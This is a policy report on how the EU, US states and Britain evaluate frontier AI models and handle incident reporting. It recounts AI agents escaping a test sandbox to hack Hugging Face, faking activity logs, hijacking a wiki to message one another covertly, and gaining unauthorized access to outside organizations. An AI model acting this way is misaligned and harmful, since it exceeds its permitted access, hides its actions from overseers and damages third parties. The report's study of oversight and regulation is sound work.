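Illinois has the strictest rule of the three states. CSIS counts it as a duty to obtain third-party evaluations, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a yearly audit of whether the developer complies with the act and has adequate internal controls. The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

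An auditor in Illinois could approve a company without running any tests on its model. If a developer's framework calls for a weapons test that is far too easy, the auditor would check that the developer ran the test, published a summary and followed up on the result. A good auditor might complain about the test, but the bill's engrossed text doesn't require the auditor to replace it with a better one. Under the EU code, an outside evaluator would have to examine the model itself. But the Illinois audit can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, which an evaluator who sees only the model might never find out.

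The rules on independence also differ. Under the Illinois text, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The AI Office is still working out its criteria. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organizations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scores would cover expertise and freedom from the developer's financial, managerial or operational influence. If high standards mean that few evaluators qualify, more developers will be able to say that they looked for one and didn't find one.

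The AI Office is also considering "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 leaves the main terms open, including whether evaluators could examine models the company uses only internally and when the company could censor their reports. A draft US bill would have the federal government license the organizations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026).

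### What the AI Office can do

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission began by asking developers, in requests of August 24, how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described these requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under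 Article 55, which include evaluation. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said not every provider had received a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. A developer that ignores the first request isn't fined immediately, but the Commission can send a second and may fine the developer if it doesn't answer that one.

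The EU AI Office has few people to evaluate models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Public lists show between about 18 and 33 models above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which leaves one or two members of the safety team for each model. With four named risks to cover per model, the team can't repeat every test a developer runs.

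Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two teams in 2027, bringing them to roughly 110 people. A report by the group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The office could still do useful work with fewer. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that it should concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models.

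The office's first formal cases may test how far its powers reach. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that the office could open proceedings against the two companies as early as December, after their AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked outside organizations. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing.

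### Testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

American officials test models from fewer companies and need the companies' consent. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, with a focus on national security. The list does not include Meta or any Chinese developer.

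In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group access to an early version of Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws without human help. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said officials were studying a possible order to make sure such models were safe before general release. The order President Trump signed in June only created a voluntary program that lets companies give the government early access to their models. The test for deciding which models the program covers is classified, so developers can't use it to check their own models in advance unless the government shares it with them.

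In its first year, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose systems that were likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability.

| Body | Models it covers | How it chooses them | Can it compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for those with systemic risk | Officials decide which providers to question or test | Yes |
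| CAISI | Models from developers with agreements | By agreement, with a focus on national security | No |
| AISI | The most capable general-purpose systems | Expected performance against the best existing systems | No |

These choices reinforce the pattern in the first table. All three bodies concentrate on the leading models, where developers already do the most testing. None of them would normally pick the 3-billion-parameter model that ranks job applicants in the earlier example. An efficient model from a small company might also be overlooked until someone noticed what it could do.

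### Joint testing by national institutes

In November 2024, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint testing exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B's academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to add false details when working from a given text. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that the results could change with small differences in method or with how testers hosted the model.

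The exercise showed that institutes can work on a shared test, and why two governments shouldn't assume their scores are comparable just because they tested the same model on the same subject. This test was easy to arrange because anyone can download Llama and the questions covered academic knowledge, which isn't secret. A joint test for weapons or hacking would be harder, since governments keep some of the questions classified and developers don't like to hand out models without safeguards.

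Proxy tests, which replace classified questions with harmless ones that need similar skills, might help with the first problem. The EU code lists them among the acceptable methods. The code also gives joint findings a possible legal use. If the AI Office endorses the network for this purpose, signatories must take into account what the network tells them about a model's risks when deciding which risks to assess. They would still have to do their own evaluations.

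### The hiring tool that nobody has to test yet

Suppose a French vendor launches its ranking software today, built on a large model with systemic risk. The model's developer already has to evaluate the model, and the AI Office can fine the developer if it doesn't. The vendor doesn't have to meet the AI Act's testing duties for the software until December 2, 2027, 16 months after the office gained its powers over the developer.

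The developer's evaluations can't fill this gap. The code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, not to the products that other companies build on them. Developers should consider foreseeable customer uses of a model, but only when assessing systemic risks. For example, an employer can't use a report that the model is bad at designing viruses to judge whether it treats women's CVs fairly.

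Even a fairness test of the underlying model would be of limited use, because the ranking also depends on the vendor's instructions to the model, any extra training on past hiring decisions and the job descriptions that employers enter. Testers therefore need to use the finished product. They could submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the applicant has a man's or a woman's name, and compare how often each group reaches the recruiter's top five. This would cost much less than a trial of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

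Some vendors will test anyway, because discrimination in hiring is already illegal and their customers may ask for evidence. But each can choose its own method until the duties begin, and doesn't have to give the AI Act's regulators the results. The vendor of the small ranking model has even less information, because nobody has to evaluate its underlying model for systemic risk.

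## What happens when an incident falls under several definitions?

A developer may have to report the same incident to several authorities by different deadlines, or to nobody, because laws differ on which harms make an incident reportable. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A California official said the state's law did not require a report, and legal experts still disagree about whether EU law did.

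### Definitions and deadlines

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53 uses "critical safety incident" and lists four events:

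- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count during an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

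Under SB 53, a developer that lost control of a model would have to report the incident even if only one person was hurt. The law's figures for catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) are not a general minimum for reporting.

New York's amended law largely follows California's list but shortens the deadline. The bill's broader 2025 version covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Illinois also reserves its catastrophic category for very large harms. CSIS found that all the current state bills it compared set the threshold for that category at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

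| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, to a national regulator | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Provider, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Signatory, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
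| California | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an authority such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, from January 2027 | Frontier developer, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

Suppose a model hacks a hospital supplier and destroys $10 million of equipment, but nobody is hurt. The attack probably counts as serious harm to property under the AI Act, but it matches nothing on California's list unless the model also deceived its developer. If a model instead disables its developer's monitoring during ordinary office work and does no damage, California might require a report, but the incident would probably not meet the AI Act's definition.

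### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. They escaped and searched for the test answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The research model did most of this.

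| Date (2026) | What each party knew or did |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Around this date, an OpenAI team notices an agent reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff decide the test can continue |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server, tells the maker of the server's software, and resumes testing |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
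| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data are affected |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its models were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

Hugging Face also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The National (2026), which could not establish whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. The FBI declined to comment. An OpenAI spokesperson later said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* doesn't specify which authorities or when.

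If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, New York's deadline would have been July 23, the EU code's July 25 and California's August 4. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly before these dates. But for a week after the intrusion ended on July 13, the victim didn't know who had attacked it and OpenAI didn't know that its models had attacked anyone. A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have changed that, but acting on the earlier alerts might have. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

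### Was it reportable in California?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. According to KQED, this was because the hack caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and because SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The first reason rules out three of the four events on California's list. The second reason is more doubtful, because SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in an independent report that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The incident might qualify as the fourth event if that deception got around OpenAI's monitoring and showed materially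 increased catastrophic risk, and if the models were above California's compute threshold. Snow may still be right, but the statute is more open to argument than his short answer suggests.

New York's law was not yet in force. Its 2025 version would have fit the incident much better, because the models acted without a user's request and technical controls failed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would also have covered the hack.

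OpenAI responded by asking California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state's attorney general sued the company anyway in November, alleging that its practices are a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't depend on SB 53's list of incidents (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

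### Was it reportable in the EU?

The main dispute is over which model the AI Act's rules cover. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and also ties the duty to report serious incidents to market access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, likewise doubts that the rules cover the research model. The exemption doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape probably doesn't count as such testing.

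Unlike the research model, Sol was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology companies, points out. OpenAI therefore had to report serious incidents involving it. Sol's agents took part in the intrusion and copied some protected data. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. This conclusion is persuasive for Sol, but if the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the same damage.

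It is also unclear whether the harm was serious enough. The Act mentions serious harm to property but doesn't specify whether the theft of code and passwords counts. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it sets a deadline specifically for serious cybersecurity breaches.

Two other OpenAI incidents show how uncertain the reporting duty is in practice. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. The company filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, although nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. But it filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it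 and was in contact with the company.

How a company chooses to describe an incident can also affect the reporting deadline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the hack mainly as a security problem and later as a case of misalignment, meaning the models pursued their task in ways nobody intended. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach but sets no deadline for reporting misalignment that causes no harm.

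### Did the EU learn of it from a blog post?

According to Stan, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a corporate blog. The complaint is plausible but unproven. OpenAI (2026) names no regulator in its July 21 disclosure. The company had connected its models to the hack only the day before, which left little time for a private warning. Hugging Face's July 16 post had already disclosed the break-in, but not OpenAI's role.

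Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic by July 31. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, and that the AI Office found these insufficient before it sent formal requests. The Commission therefore heard from OpenAI directly, but these accounts don't establish whether that happened before July 21.

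Even if Benifei is right, OpenAI may not have broken the law, because the code's five-day deadline had not passed when the company published its post.

### Ten incidents put through one framework

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote their own framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then applied it to ten documented cases. It has eight criteria:

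| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? |
| Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? |
| Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with a weapon of mass destruction, did model weights leak, or did the developer lose control? |
| Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? |
| Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 on a five-level scale? |
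| Spread | Does containing it take international coordination? |
| Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share? |

The framework assigns "escalate" directly to any incident that meets the third criterion, whether or not anyone has been harmed, and to any incident with severe harm that spreads across borders. It assigns "alert" to near misses and less severe cross-border incidents, and discards the rest.

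Five of the ten cases escalated. One was a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude, and two were linked to Russian disinformation. The other two involved large numbers of sexual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users. Two more cases produced alerts. One was an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and the other was an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code.

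The framework excluded the other three. In an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Military targeting software was out of scope. In the last case, OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The framework treated the role of OpenAI's system as a missed chance to detect the danger rather than a cause of the attack.

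The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. The Hugging Face incident happened after the study's April 2026 cutoff for regulation, but it would probably have escalated immediately because OpenAI lost control of its models, without anyone needing to decide whether stolen code was serious harm to property.

Gomez and colleagues blame four features of existing rules for missed incidents. Most triggers require confirmed harm, which a developer often can't see. If a user asks a model for help with a weapon, the developer has a record of the conversation but may never learn what the user did next. The rules also assess each incident alone.

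A fundamental rights threshold is hard to apply because a developer can't easily tell from its data whether a product has infringed those rights. California's figures for catastrophic risk are precise but very high. The study treats those figures as if they were SB 53's general reporting threshold, which makes the law look narrower than it is.

The last problem is that the rules are written for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule that required a report whenever such users existed would apply permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting abnormal changes instead, much as banks watch for fraud losses above a set tolerance. If the tolerance were 0.08%, OpenAI would have to report once about 70,000 more people a week showed these signs. But developers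 would first have to agree on what to count.

The study's ten cases were chosen to cover particular risks, so they can't show how often real laws miss incidents. Gomez and colleagues also wrote the framework and judged the cases themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. The deepfake case shows how much judgment this took. They concluded that the combined harm reached the level needed to escalate, although it didn't reach level 4 in any single category. The study gives stronger evidence that the gaps exist than that this framework would close them.

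### How small harms stay below a threshold

Thousands of users, acting independently, used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that one image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity. At those scores, a regulator that assessed each image separately would rate every one below level 4, however many there were.

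Suppose, purely for illustration, that each image did $500 of harm. At the peak rate, the total would pass $1 billion in about 12 days:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ ($500 × 6,700 × 24) ≈ 12.4

California would still not count this as a catastrophe. Its definition requires the damage to come from a single incident, and counts damage to property but not to dignity. The EU's clause on fundamental rights has no minimum number of victims, so it might cover even one image. But a developer would first have to work out which legal obligation the image had infringed.

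The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer incidents. The criteria for a major incident include more than 100,000 affected clients and costs above €100,000. A firm must also treat smaller incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria.

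Suppose a fault in a large bank's payment app recurs four times in six months. Each time, it affects a different group of 30,000 clients and costs €30,000. No single failure passes either threshold, but together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, so the bank has to report them.

A similar rule would suit AI because one model can repeat the same mistake for thousands of customers. An employer whose hiring software wrongly rejects three women may see nothing unusual, but the vendor could find the same fault at 2,000 employers. The rule would need a definition of "root cause" narrower than "the model gave bad advice", which would combine almost all incidents, but broader than "this exact prompt produced this exact answer", which would combine almost none. Also, no single developer can see a pattern that spans several companies' models.

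### What authorities can tell each other

California's SB 53 keeps incident reports out of the state's public-records system, according to the bill text published by Sidley. The Office of Emergency Services can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after weighing risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't list foreign regulators among the recipients. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the office's yearly public report combines and anonymizes the incidents, so it may not reveal which developer's model failed.

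In the EU, national regulators must immediately tell the Commission about serious incidents reported to them. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without one, the AI Office could discuss what OpenAI had published about Hugging Face with California officials, but not the confidential parts of a report. The developer could send the same report to both the AI Office and California.

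The Hugging Face case shows why sharing matters. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face passwords. The companies didn't connect these findings until July 20, three days after OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. An authority with both sets of evidence might have connected them sooner.

Private agreements can restrict information too. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine the models' behavior over 18 days. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. A regulator therefore can't determine from their report whether OpenAI should have stopped the test in May or June.

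California may eventually receive fewer incident reports. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the federal rule need not require a report to California. A developer could then comply by reporting only to the federal government, and California would depend on federal officials to pass the information on.

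## Should the schemes be aligned, and how could that be done?

Governments and AI developers would gain more from measuring AI systems in the same way than from sorting them into the same categories. With shared measurements, a regulator in Brussels could use the results of a test done in London even if the EU and the UK classified the model differently. Shared categories would save companies some legal work, but any flaw in a category would then affect every jurisdiction that used it. Most of the evidence concerns frontier models, so it is a weaker guide to hiring tools and chips.

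### The case for separate schemes

Some schemes serve different purposes. Maldonado wants Congress to adopt a single definition of a frontier model, but would keep frontier laws separate from laws on how people use AI, with cross-references between them. If frontier laws also covered discrimination and surveillance, the frontier category would become a "catch-all". The small model that ranks job applicants supports this view. Neither its training compute nor a weapons test would reveal its unfairness, so a merged category would still need a separate test for that.

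That argument doesn't justify every difference. For example, the EU and California both use training compute to identify the most capable models but set different thresholds.

Separate schemes can also cover risks that others miss. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, the early version of Mythos, more than once on a simulated corporate network. In the most recent evaluation, the model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, according to Anterola and colleagues, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, but Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold for classifying the stronger model. Anthropic still limited access to Mythos Preview, though CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled it to.

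Overlapping schemes don't help when they all miss the same models. California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26 training operations, so none of them covers an efficient model trained with less. Only the EU could still cover it, through its power to designate smaller models.

A third argument is that states can learn from each other's experiments. CSIS gives the example of California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer state bills includes this requirement. However, legislators removed most of the contested provisions before anyone had to comply with them, so they learned what companies would oppose but not what would work. The Illinois audit requirement could be a more useful experiment, because California and New York have similar laws without it. But the first audits aren't due until 2028,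 and a draft bill in the US House would override state laws on AI development for three years.

### The case for alignment

Companies that sell AI in several countries have to work out their duties separately for each one. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability*, cite an estimate from APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies, that compatible rules could increase cross-border AI services by 11% to 44% a year. The estimate is wide and covers AI services in general, so it is little help in estimating the cost of having two thresholds for frontier models.

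Their health-care example is also doubtful. They suggest that an algorithm built to satisfy the EU's strict data rules could violate American state laws that permit broader collection of biometric data, but a company doesn't break a law by collecting less data than the law permits.

The argument about small companies is more convincing. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to write separate documents for regulators, but a small company that sells hiring software in France, Colorado and South Korea has to check three definitions with far fewer lawyers.

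Aligning the schemes would also make test results easier to compare, and it might stop developers from matching whichever competitor has the weakest threshold. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts a looser or vaguer trigger, the others come under pressure to follow. The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic cited its competitors when it narrowed its promise to pause, which fits the argument, but Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation five months after OpenAI stopped treating manipulation as a critical risk.

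### Agreement on how to govern, disagreement on what

CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments that companies made in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic for future legislation. All nine call for a published safety framework and for steps to assess and reduce risks. All except Anthropic's proposal also require security measures, and seven of the nine protect whistleblowers.

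The frameworks differ much more in what they cover:

| Question of scope | Narrower answers | Broader answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties? | Only developers (California's SB 53, New York, Massachusetts) | Also outside evaluators (Illinois, Michigan); SB 1047 added operators of computing clusters |
| Which models? | Above 10^26 operations, often with a test of revenue or cost | Above 10^25, plus smaller models that the AI Office designates (EU) |
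| Which risks? | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control; most bills add loss of control | Also manipulation and risks to fundamental rights (EU) |
| Which harms are serious enough? | Dozens of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage | Also disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm (EU) |

The agreement among these nine frameworks is less impressive than it looks because, as CSIS explains, many of the same people and companies shaped them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 before he worked on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead one of the code's drafting groups and co-wrote the report that California commissioned after the veto. Also, SB 1047 never became law, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills had not passed when CSIS wrote.

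Alignment can also weaken rules. Once California had settled on SB 53, the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly became more like it, which CSIS calls a possible "lock-in effect". New York dropped its bill's ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers now face more similar laws in California and New York, but New York's is weaker than the version its legislature first passed.

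### Developers' frameworks and formal standards

Lawmakers could instead borrow from industries that have managed risk for decades. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards such as ISO 31000, which covers general risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI.

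Under the standards, an organization should explain how it measures the likelihood and consequences of a harm and how these determine the level of risk. The developers mostly described a dangerous ability and listed safeguards for it, without estimating how likely or how severe the harm would be. It was therefore unclear whether a given level meant the same amount of risk for different dangers, even within one company. Two companies could both report a "high" result and mean very different probabilities of disaster.

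The standards also have gaps. ISO reviews its standards only about every five years, and those in the comparison rarely cover practices that some developers already use, such as quick tests that trigger a deeper investigation. They don't share a definition of risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the medical-device standard ISO 14971 combines the probability of a harm with its severity, as the EU AI Act does.

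Ziosi and colleagues recommend tying AI thresholds explicitly to severity and likelihood. Several of the frameworks they studied have since changed, but the recommendation still applies to thresholds that companies describe only in words.

### Converting thresholds into expected harm

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues published a method for doing this. For each type of attack, they calculate:

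Expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They make the calculation with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. The numbers here are invented for illustration and describe one kind of attack on small businesses:

| | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% |
| Harm per success | $50,000 | $50,000 |
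| Expected yearly harm | $5 million | $9 million |

The model adds $4 million a year. An assessor would repeat this for every type of attack and add up the differences.

The last step adjusts for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1. Open weights count as 2, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. For attackers of middling skill, Anterola and colleagues use 0.55 for public access with safety filters and 0.009 for access limited to vetted customers. In the example, the added harm would be:

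- $8 million with open weights
- $4 million with public access
- $2.2 million with filters
- $36,000 with vetted customers only

This approach puts different companies' thresholds on one scale. A test of OpenAI's High threshold provides evidence about how many attempts there would be and how likely they are to succeed, while Google DeepMind's threshold already refers to added expected harm. The approach also shows why a developer might safely sell a model to hospitals but not safely publish its weights.

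### A provisional threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. They divided this among ten types of attack and estimated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. To keep the added cost below $1 billion, a figure taken from California's SB 53, the developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them (1 ÷ 67.9).

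These figures are very uncertain. They rise and fall with the estimate for cybercrime, which has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves, including the release factors. Their figure is a yearly total of mostly small incidents, whereas California's $1 billion refers to a single incident. They also left out how AI helps defenders, although they calculate that about $18 billion would remain even if defenders canceled out all the added phishing, fraud and other low-skill attacks.

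The estimate is also too low because the calculation counts only the additional attempts, which assumes that criminals who were already active gain nothing from the model. In the small example, this gives an added harm of 200 × 15% × $50,000, or $1.5 million, instead of $4 million.

A bigger problem with using the dollar figure as a threshold is that most of the $67.9 billion comes from low-skill attacks. A model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion, so the $1 billion limit would rule out public access to it too.

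Anterola and colleagues therefore base their provisional threshold on the simulation itself. If a model completed all 32 steps of the attack at least some of the time, its developer would have to strengthen the model's safeguards. The rule fixes the software around the model and sets a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, because models do better when they can process more text.

They try to guard against a lucky result by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the statistical method they specify, a single success always meets that condition; one success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower bound of about 0.25%. The rule therefore counts any success, which is simple but doesn't guard against luck as they intended.

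OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of its ten attempts, yet OpenAI had already treated it as High in February 2026. The shared threshold would have applied later than OpenAI's own, which is acceptable for a minimum that companies can exceed. The shared threshold would have made the most difference at Anthropic, but no law enforces it, because SB 53 penalizes a developer only for breaking its own framework.

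### Why biology and AI research got different answers

Anterola and colleagues could not set a threshold for biological weapons. In cybersecurity, breach reports and simulated networks can show that an estimate was wrong, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no record of attempts, success rates or harm to check an estimate against.

The tests are also less complete. A biological attack has several stages and fails if any necessary one does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and a 1% chance of completing everything after that. The overall chance of success is 0.5%. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise it only to 1%, so a near-perfect score on a written test could greatly overstate the danger.

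No single existing test covered the whole process, had been validated by several organizations, and left room for higher scores. Anthropic's own trials came closest. In them, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but the later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

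For automated AI research, they proposed a limit on the speed of progress. A developer would cross it if its models improved at least five times as fast as an earlier trend for at least three months. They didn't try to calculate harm, because faster progress could make many different dangers worse.

They derived this from the companies' existing thresholds. Over a year, Anthropic's doubled rate gives one extra year of progress. If the "several months" in OpenAI's threshold means three, its fivefold rate gives the same amount:

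(2 − 1) × 12 months = (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is a gain of about 44 points a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16 but well short of the limit.

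The two thresholds are less interchangeable than the equation implies. A year of progress at 2.7 times the trend would exceed the doubling in Anthropic's threshold but never reach the shared limit. The index also can't show whether automation caused the acceleration, although faster progress might justify more caution whatever its cause.

### Matching tables

Faveri and colleagues recommend crosswalks, tables that match the terms of one set of rules to those of another. Such a table could translate some labels but not others:

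| Known label | Label to find | Does the first determine the second? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model (California) | Systemic risk (EU) | Yes, as a presumption, because 10^26 is above 10^25 |
| Systemic risk (EU) | Frontier model (California) | Only if the training compute is known |
| High-risk system (EU) | High-impact AI (South Korea) | Depends on the use: both lists include hiring, but only the EU's includes grading university exams |
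| High in cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Frontier model (California) | No |

A crosswalk would be cheap and would not require any government to change its law. It would help the vendor of the hiring tool most, since lists of uses are fairly easy to compare. Someone would have to update it each time a law changed, as the EU, New York and Colorado rules all have.

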